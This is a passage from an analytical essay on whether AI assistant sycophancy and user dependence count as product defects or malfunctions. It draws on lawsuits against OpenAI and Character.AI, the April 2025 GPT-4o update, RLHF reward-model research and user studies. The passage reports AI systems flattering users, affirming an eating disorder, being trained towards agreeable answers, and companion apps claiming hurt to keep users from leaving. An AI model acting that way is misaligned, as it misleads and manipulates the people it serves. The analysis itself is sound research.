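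Plaintiffs in a group of similar cases described the alleged defects in more detail when they asked a court to coordinate the cases. They say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence through features such as a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, persistent efforts to continue the conversation, and constant availability. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the request concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and that the request is a partisan document. Several of the features the plaintiffs blame are reasons people like ChatGPT, so under a risk-utility test they would probably have to show that OpenAI could have made it less dangerous while keeping most of the benefits.

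Some suits concern harm to other people. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT either had a defect that kept it from connecting the warning signs or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. Only the first sounds like a malfunction, but her lawyers can argue both. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, and Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports its argument that ChatGPT is not a product. It asked again in November after the plaintiffs amended their claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

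Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. These suits rely on consumer laws (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A claim that a company misled its customers depends on how the product differs from what the company told them about it. This is close to Franssen's idea that a designer's predictions have the force of a promise.

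### What courts have decided, and what the parties settled

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss Garcia's case. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle lawsuit over teen’s suicide linked to chatbot* reports that she rejected the companies' argument that the Constitution's free speech protections barred the suit. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the case can continue.

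Lawyers disagree about whether she decided that a chatbot is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she treated it as one because the allegations concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence's point of view, says the question remained open. Both readings are understandable, since a ruling that lets claims about an app's design go ahead is not a final judgment about chatbots in general.

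The case never reached that final judgment. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and unpleasant, so the settlements are not evidence that the chatbot was defective. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October.

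The main rulings in the OpenAI cases have been about procedure. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered twelve cases, including the Raines', to proceed together on 3 February, and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself, continue its suit alongside a state case over her death. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had objected to two lawsuits about the same events. Seeborg found the allegations different enough for both to continue, but did not decide whether they were true.

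In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a young user, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict in June. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content she saw there. Meta said it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling. The jury did not need to find that Instagram had malfunctioned, and people suing over chatbots hope to make a similar argument. But a chatbot writes its own replies, so it may be harder to separate its design from its content.

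Other courts have been less receptive. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had designed its service to be addictive, because New York law requires a physical injury for this kind of product claim. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the design was good.

### Defect and malfunction

If a jury finds that ChatGPT's design was defective, it will have decided that the design fell below a legal standard of safety and contributed to an injury, and, under the risk-utility test, that its benefits did not justify the danger. It will not have decided that any copy failed to do what OpenAI intended, or that any part of the model failed to do what training had favoured. A failure-to-warn verdict would establish even less about the model, because OpenAI might be able to remove the defect by changing an on-screen notice.

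A manufacturing defect is much closer to an ordinary malfunction, and courts sometimes use a malfunction as evidence of a defect. If the steering of a new car suddenly fails, an American court may infer that the car was defective even if nobody can identify the faulty part. The European directive requires courts to presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. Neither rule makes a malfunction necessary for proving a defect, but a claimant whose AI assistant flattered her without obviously malfunctioning has to prove the defect another way.

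A plaintiff can also lose for reasons unrelated to how the assistant behaved. The court may decide that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, that something else caused the injury, or that the law doesn't compensate that sort of loss. Suppose two people receive the same flattering answer from the same model. One develops a medically recognised psychological illness as a result, and the other loses £40,000 on a café. Under the European directive, only the person who became ill could recover damages.

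## Is flattery by an assistant a malfunction?

Flattery by an assistant may be a dysfunction, meaning that the assistant failed at its job, or a misfunction, meaning that it did its job but with an avoidable bad side effect. Which one it is depends partly on what the flattery is about.

### Facts, judgements and feelings

Du and colleagues divide AI flattery into three kinds. Informational sycophancy is agreement with a demonstrably false claim, such as a user's statement that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Cognitive sycophancy is uncritical agreement with a judgement or with reasoning. For example, a student says that failing one exam has ruined her future, and the assistant replies that she is probably right. Affective sycophancy reinforces a feeling. For example, the assistant tells a man who is furious with a colleague that anyone in his position would feel the same, and he gets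 angrier.

An assistant that confirms the mistake about Sydney has failed to inform its user, and informing people is a large part of an assistant's purpose. If other versions usually correct such mistakes, this one seems to dysfunction. The furious man may only have wanted sympathy, which he got, so his extra anger is more like a side effect. The café owner's case is closer to the Sydney case, because she asked for an assessment, and an assessment that ignores the size of the village is poor even if every sentence in it is true.

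Sympathy and agreement are often appropriate, so a definition of flattery has to leave room for them. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions, all of which an answer must meet to count as sycophantic:

- the user expresses or implies a belief, a preference or a view of herself;
- the answer moves towards it; and
- the move makes the answer less reliable, for example because it leaves out a correction or accepts a premise without examining it.

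Kind words to a bereaved user meet the first two conditions but not the third. The café answer meets all three, since the owner obviously hoped her plan was good and the assistant praised it instead of warning her.

The second condition is hard to check from a single answer, because the assistant might have given anyone the same favourable answer. One solution is to describe the same quarrel to it from each side. *When the market asks no price* reports that on ELEPHANT, a test of social flattery, models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48 per cent of cases. Two people who contradict each other can't usually both be right, so in many of those cases the verdict must have depended on who was asking.

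### From raters to answers

Du and colleagues attribute an AI system's flattery to its training data, training objective and design. They say the system has no motive to flatter, unlike a courtier who wants something from a king. Researchers have studied three stages of this process: what raters prefer, what the scoring model learns from those preferences, and how the assistant then behaves.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined human preference data that Anthropic had collected. For each pair of answers, the researchers recorded 23 features and which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of preference. But people also favored truthful answers, and this preference conflicts with the preference for agreement only when the user is wrong.

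More recently, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters who prefer that an assistant agree with correct statements aren't teaching it to flatter. The remaining pressure towards flattery varies with the subject, the user's openness and the instructions given to raters.

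A reward model predicts people's ratings. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested several public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

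Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the probability of an answer after training is:

P_new(y) = P_old(y) × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

- *y* is an answer to a particular prompt.
- *P_old* and *P_new* are its probabilities before and after this stage of training.
- *r(y)* is the score that the reward model gives it.
- *β* is how strongly training pushes towards high scores.
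- *Z* is a number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model flatters people half the time, and that flattering answers score 2 and honest ones score 1. After training, the model will flatter people 73 per cent of the time if *β* is 1, and 88 per cent if *β* is 2. If the scores are swapped, the same training reduces flattery to 27 or 12 per cent. The result also depends on how often the model flattered people before training. With *β* at 1, a model that started at 1 per cent would still flatter people less than 3 per cent of the time.

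A reward model can make an assistant flatter people more even if it scores honest answers higher on average. Suppose honest answers always score 1, while nine in ten flattering answers score 0 and the rest score 5, so that flattery averages 0.5. If the assistant starts by flattering people half the time and *β* is 0.1, flattery falls slightly, to 49 per cent. But if *β* is 1, it rises to 85 per cent, because the formula gives much more weight to the few answers that score 5. A developer who compared only the average scores would not expect this increase.

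Shapira and colleagues also tested their theory on a real model. They had it write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers produced more flattery on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less where it favoured correction. This is good evidence that the scores determine whether flattery increases or decreases, at least for flattery about facts. The same experiment is harder to run on judgements, such as whether a plan for a café is good, because they have no answer key.

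They suspect that flattery will be worse if the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because she is more likely to share the mistake in it. They did not test this, but people who use a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own prompts, as the café owner did when she rated an answer about her plan.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's two accounts of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o explain how a company with many tests could release a flatterer without meaning to.

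OpenAI wanted to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. It usually tests many small changes separately and then combines them into an update. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent information, and each had looked beneficial by itself. The new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The flattery seems to have come from combining the changes. OpenAI had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

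Memory may play a role, which would fit a prediction by Du and colleagues that personalised flattery does more damage than generic flattery. They imagine a user who wants to put all his retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. "That's a great idea" may not persuade him, but he may find it harder to ignore praise that mentions his expertise in finance and his careful attention to the market.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and conversation generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Users in a small trial also liked the model. Employees who knew the Model Spec well then talked to it in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time and was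 researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of this was yet part of the release process.

OpenAI relied on good test results despite a few people's unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as the company had hoped. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. OpenAI said this change reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

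Some of the flattery was more serious than excessive praise. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics were good, and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These measures are sensible, but they rely on OpenAI's own early diagnosis. The company did not report an experiment that removed the update's changes one at a time, so it is hard to know how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed to the sycophancy.

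### What flattery does to people

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case, but ordinary assistants of the time also flattered people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. In one case described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

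The figure of 49 per cent summarises three sets of requests. On general questions about personal matters, people endorsed the user's actions or plans 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models still affirmed 51 per cent of the posts. The third set described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47 per cent. The differences between models and people appear to be in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero cannot be calculated.

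Cheng and colleagues tested models from the period of GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have since surpassed. Their results are strong evidence about those assistants but do not show how much today's assistants flatter people. Complaints continued after OpenAI withdrew its update. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. One user wrote that ChatGPT 5 "agrees with everything". But such complaints are a poor way to measure a trend. Another user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account.

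Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out whether flattery affects people. In the first two, people imagined being in a conflict in which most Reddit users would have blamed them, then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. The table compares people who received affirming replies with those who received disapproving ones.

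| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirming ones.

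The experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of each difference came from affirmation making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them less sure. They also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, without checking whether anyone apologised in real life. Still, a candid assistant would presumably have disapproved in many of these cases, so comparing affirmation with disapproval is the right way to judge the design.

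People rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again.

The first experiment also helps address the earlier concern that training might select for a warm tone and pick up flattery along with it. It tested all four combinations of affirming or disapproving content and warm or machine-like style. Affirming replies received higher quality ratings, while style made no significant difference. If professional raters react the same way, training on their approval would select for the flattery itself. However, the participants were not training a model, and they judged only replies about personal conflicts.

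### Six standards, one update

The GPT-4o update met some of the standards discussed so far and failed others.

| Standard | Did the update fall short? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training objective | Probably not | The new mix of reward signals seems to have favoured agreeable answers, and the model gave them |
| Maker's intention | Yes | OpenAI wanted a more effective assistant and got one that it called "overly supportive but disingenuous" |
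| Published specification | Yes | The Model Spec discourages sycophancy |
| Type misfunction | Yes | Flattery was a typical side effect, and the previous version did the same job with less of it |
| The user's reasons | Yes, for anyone who wanted an honest assessment | Its praise was a poor guide to whether a plan was good |
| Harm | Probably, for some users | It depends on what each person would have done after a more candid answer |

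The training objective is the only standard by which the update probably did well. The model can be said to have worked as designed only in this sense, which doesn't defend OpenAI against criticism under the other five standards. OpenAI chose the reward signals to get a good assistant, so a model that scores well on them and flatters its users shows that the signals were badly chosen.

The maker's intention and the specification lead to the same verdict on most of the flattery, but they might lead to different ones on the eating disorder affirmations. OpenAI plainly did not intend ChatGPT to encourage anyone to starve. But the reply may not have violated the Model Spec's default against sycophancy, because users can override that default and this user explicitly asked for the affirmations. The reply might still have violated other rules.

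Misfunction and harm also differ. Noshin and colleagues found that flattery merely irritated many users. One complained that every answer to his technical questions began with praise for the question, when he just wanted the answer. The praise didn't seriously harm him, but he had reason to prefer a version without it, much as the owner of a squealing car has reason to prefer a quiet one.

The update's failure looks more like a misfunction than a dysfunction, because its results in mathematics and coding suggest that it could still do much of its work. The evidence for this is weaker if that work includes judging people's plans and decisions, since OpenAI had no test of whether the model's praise was deserved. If the update was much worse at such judgments than earlier versions, it was also dysfunctional in that respect.

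### If people prefer it

On Franssen's account, a product malfunctions only if it gives people who want its intended result a reason not to use it. The people in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering GPT-4o, and the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the affirming replies. It may seem strange to say they had a reason not to use something they preferred.

People can prefer a product because they are mistaken about it. Customers trying out bathroom scales in a shop might well prefer one that shows everyone as five kilograms lighter than they are. Anyone who wants to know their weight still has a reason not to use that scale, and would see this once they learned of the error. Cheng and colleagues found that people often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If those people wanted an objective opinion, they had a reason to use a different model.

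One participant in the Reddit discussions relied heavily on ChatGPT for his startup and began to suspect that it would support anything. He tested this by proposing some ideas with weak business logic, and it supported those too. He could still have used it to write emails, but not to judge whether his next idea was any good.

Flattery can still affect people who recognise it. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people responded well to praise from a computer even when they recognised that it was insincere. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, people trusted a reply less if they believed it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. So labelling replies "written by AI" would probably not solve the problem.

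The objection is stronger for people who know the assistant flatters them and want it to. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often actively sought affirmation, and they argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. A flattering assistant serves such a person well if she wants a few kind words before bed. She may still have reason to avoid it for other purposes. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT unquestioningly gave him the illness statistics he asked for, and that reading them made his anxiety worse.

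OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and said it would let users choose between several. An encouraging personality that people knowingly select would satisfy those who want affirmation without misleading those who don't, and would avoid some of the worry about paternalism. The fact that some users want affirmation is a good reason to offer such a personality, but not to give it to a café owner who asked whether her plan would work.

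### Could a trained assistant avoid it?

A side effect counts as a misfunction only if the makers could have avoided it. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that sycophancy is built into systems trained by reward and is not "a correctable training bug". If she is right, an assistant's flattery might not be a misfunction, just as a petrol engine's fumes are not.

Sarma argues that this kind of training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score, so a large enough gain in one can always compensate for a loss in another. Suppose accuracy adds 100 points to an answer's score and user satisfaction normally adds 10. The system will still sacrifice accuracy if a false answer raises satisfaction by 101 points. A person committed to honesty would refuse that trade. By the same reasoning, Sarma writes that ChatGPT "did not malfunction" in a 2023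 legal case when it invented court decisions for a lawyer's brief and then confirmed that they were real.

The example shows that a trade between accuracy and satisfaction is possible, but not how often it happens. If developers limited the satisfaction score to 50 points, satisfaction alone could never outweigh accuracy. Flattery would still be possible, because the reward model might mistake a false answer for an accurate one. But a side effect does not have to be impossible to count as avoided. A petrol engine that produces ten times as much smoke as comparable engines has something wrong with it, even though every petrol engine produces some.

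The experiments by Shapira and colleagues also suggest that optimising for reward does not always increase flattery. On most of their prompts, the reward models scored corrections higher than agreement on average, and selecting high-scoring answers to those prompts made the model more truthful. The researchers cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting points for agreement before choosing the highest-scoring answer.

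Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing flattery. In the example where flattering answers score 2 and honest ones score 1, the penalty is one point. This makes the scores equal, so training does not reduce existing flattery either, and the model still flatters people 50 per cent of the time. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, because an assistant should agree with people who are right. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, and training for high scores may produce forms of flattery that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested how well their penalty would preserve the assistant's usefulness.

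OpenAI's response to the problems with the GPT-4o update provides better evidence. It restored the previous version, which had been doing the same job for the same users a few days earlier and whose answers it described as more balanced. OpenAI lost some other improvements by going back and published no figures for the reduction in flattery, but it evidently thought the older version was good enough to give to everyone. It also reduced the flattery overnight by changing the system prompt, without retraining the model, which suggests that some of the flattery was easy to avoid.

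It is less clear that developers could have avoided the milder flattery of other assistants. Cheng and colleagues showed that a much less flattering assistant was possible by building a disapproving model for their live experiment. People rated the affirming model only about 9 per cent higher in quality, which may be close enough to call the two comparable. However, the researchers designed the other model to disapprove, so it might have criticised people who deserved support. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic of the 11 commercial models they tested endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. Those models are therefore not evidence that a company could have made a popular assistant as candid as an ordinary group of strangers. If a company does make one that is equally useful, assistants that flatter people more will misfunction by comparison.

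## Is an assistant defective if its users come to depend on it?

People with poor eyesight depend on their glasses, and people with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin. They would find it very hard to stop using them, but few would say this dependence harms them. So if someone finds it hard to give up an AI assistant, that alone does not show that the assistant has harmed her, let alone that it is defective. Whether it has harmed her depends on what she uses it for and what she loses by using it.

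### Three kinds of dependence

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an assistant every week to write letters in French, which she doesn't know and doesn't want to learn. She relies on it as she might rely on a translator. This reliance harms her if the letters contain mistakes she cannot detect, or if the service closes when she has no other way to write to her customers. Otherwise, it doesn't seem to harm her.

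A person who depends on an assistant can also lose a skill. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. It says this doesn't make them less able to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. But a sailor who wanted to cross the Atlantic with a sextant would have a reason to mind losing the skill. Losing a skill harms a person, by the standard of her own goals, if she wanted the skill for its own sake or needs it for something else, such as checking the assistant's work.

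Users can also become emotionally attached to an assistant. A widower may look forward all day to his evening conversation with a chatbot. If he sees his friends as often as before and sleeps better, he has little to complain about. Judged by his own goals, the attachment harms him if it keeps him from people he would like to see, or if he wants to stop and can't.

### Losing a skill, or never gaining one

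Students practise mathematics so they can later do it without help, which makes a school a good place to test whether AI assistance affects learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost reports that the trial took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, and that its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the semester's curriculum.

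One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had safeguards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it was designed, with teachers' input, to give students hints instead of answers.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the same paper, reports that students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the textbook group during practice, and students with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better. All the students then took an exam without AI, and the GPT Base group's grades were 17 per cent lower than the textbook group's. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have missed this loss. Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" while practising. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented a similar loss in the group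 that used it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults using a newer model, GPT-5. In their first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an assistant that already had the solutions. Those with the assistant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone, and skipped problems nearly twice as often.

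This comparison may have been unfair because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. More weak participants may therefore have remained in the AI group. The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone without help at the start. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not.

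The participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so some may have lost interest when they had to work without the assistant, without becoming any worse at fractions. Liu and colleagues would still consider this harmful, because people who give up quickly learn less. But the final problems came only minutes after the assistance ended, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts.

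*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found similar results among 52 professional programmers, mostly junior engineers, who were learning an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. According to Anthropic, where both researchers worked, those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner than those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did much worse on a quiz afterwards, especially on questions about finding errors in code.

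| Experiment | Test | Score after working with AI | Score after working without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | 71% | 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | A new programming library | 50% | 67% |

These averages combine people who used the assistant in very different ways. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that the programmers who asked conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had the AI write the code scored below 40 per cent. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may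 already have been keener to learn. The school trial is better evidence on this point, because the researchers decided which students would get hints.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes an expert who gets worse through lack of practice from a novice who never becomes good. The expert is worse off than she used to be. The novice, who couldn't debug code last year and still can't, is worse off only than she would have been if she had practised. On the counterfactual account of harm, both have been harmed.

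Some novices want to learn the skill they use an assistant for. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes interviews with junior software developers, most of whom said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One expected never to become as good as someone who had grown up without AI. This loss would be a harm given the developer's own goals, although the developer cannot know how good they would otherwise have become.

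None of this shows how common the problem is. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that AI companies' usage data record what people do with an assistant, not whether they could do it alone. Controlled experiments measure unaided ability directly, but only in narrow groups. Fan says existing measurements cannot settle whether AI has eroded people's skills across whole populations, and does not claim that it has.

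### Was the lost learning avoidable?

GPT Base's effect on learning counts as a misfunction only if it was avoidable. GPT Tutor is strong evidence that it was avoidable, since both tools used the same model in the same school.

However, the verdict depends on what GPT Base was for. If it was meant to teach mathematics, the lower exam grades show that it failed at its main job. If it was meant to answer questions about mathematics, it did its job, and the lower grades were a bad side effect. GPT Tutor is then a good alternative for a student who is revising, but its hints would only delay a nurse who has to convert a dose before her shift ends.

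General assistants serve both people who want to learn and people who only want an answer, so their makers could offer a study mode and a quick-answer mode. This would cost little, but students might not use the study mode. The students in Turkey could not switch from GPT Tutor to GPT Base during practice, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' participants asked for answers when they had the choice. A company could hide the quick-answer mode from students, but it would first have to know who was a student, and adults learning in their spare time might resent the restriction.

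GPT Tutor also relied on teachers. They could contribute to a program that covered four lessons, but not to one that has to answer any question. An assistant that gives hints without teachers' help might be less effective. So the trial is a strong argument against using the plain version for maths practice in schools, but a weaker one against general assistants.

### Does heavy use make people lonely?

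In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, studied emotional dependence. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal subjects (such as what they were grateful for), impersonal subjects (such as the history of technology) or anything they liked.

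On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but spent slightly less time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so both changes could be due to something else, such as the holidays or the season. The researchers measured emotional dependence by how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how upset they were without it. Dependence was usually low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

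People who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to be lonelier, to see less of other people and to depend more on the chatbot. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but loneliness that began later could still have led people to use ChatGPT more. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, and he becomes lonelier and spends his evenings talking to ChatGPT. His results would look the same as those of a man whom ChatGPT had made lonely. Loneliness and use could also increase each other, if he turns to the chatbot because he is lonely and then stops accepting invitations. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to different amounts of use, including none.

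The comparison between voice and text is somewhat better, because the researchers did randomly assign people to use one or the other. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though the advantage faded with heavy use. However, people with a voice chatbot also used it for longer. Comparing only people with equal times therefore loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because someone who types for six minutes a day may differ from someone who talks for six minutes.

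Surprisingly, among heavy users, those assigned impersonal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and advice rather than affection, but did not test this explanation.

### Flattery and other people

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how flattering AI affects people's relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured only immediate reactions. They randomly assigned participants either to have 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group with no AI.

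People with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version. They spent about as much time with others but seemed to enjoy it less. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a difference of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think friends and family became less satisfying partly because the AI came so close to matching them.

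Because people were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that the flattery lowered their satisfaction. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel understood. The effect was also small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers chose topics where people might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship, so flattery may matter less in ordinary conversations. They found no difference between the versions in people's overall emotional state, and they do not know whether the effect on satisfaction would grow or level off after three weeks.

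A less flattering version was clearly possible, since the neutral version used the same model with a second step that removed affirming language from its answers. But people may not want it: in another of the experiments, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that it gave the most useful advice.

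Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of AI personalities is unlikely to solve the problem. Their result also makes it harder to judge whether the harm is avoidable. The neutral version seems comparable for someone who wants advice about her job, but it is worse for someone who wants to feel understood. If Ibrahim and colleagues are right, feeling so well understood by the AI also made other people less satisfying. Designers might then be able to reduce this side effect only by reducing the benefit, as with the fumes from a petrol engine.

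### Companions that make it hard to leave

Companion apps such as Replika offer a friend or romantic partner instead of a general assistant. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) discusses users who feel guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting it. Some companions have made this worse by claiming to be hurt or afraid. One Replika user wrote on Reddit that he knew his companion was a program but felt responsible for her, and wanted to be sure she would be all right if he ever stopped talking to her.

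Knox and colleagues point out that, unlike people, AI companions may persist indefinitely, so these relationships have no natural end. They suggest several reasons why a companion might discourage people from leaving, including its training data, commercial pressure and engagement targets, which the makers of the chatbot XiaoIce adopted explicitly. They present these causes as hypotheses for others to test. They give good reasons to worry but don't estimate how many people stay with a companion out of guilt.

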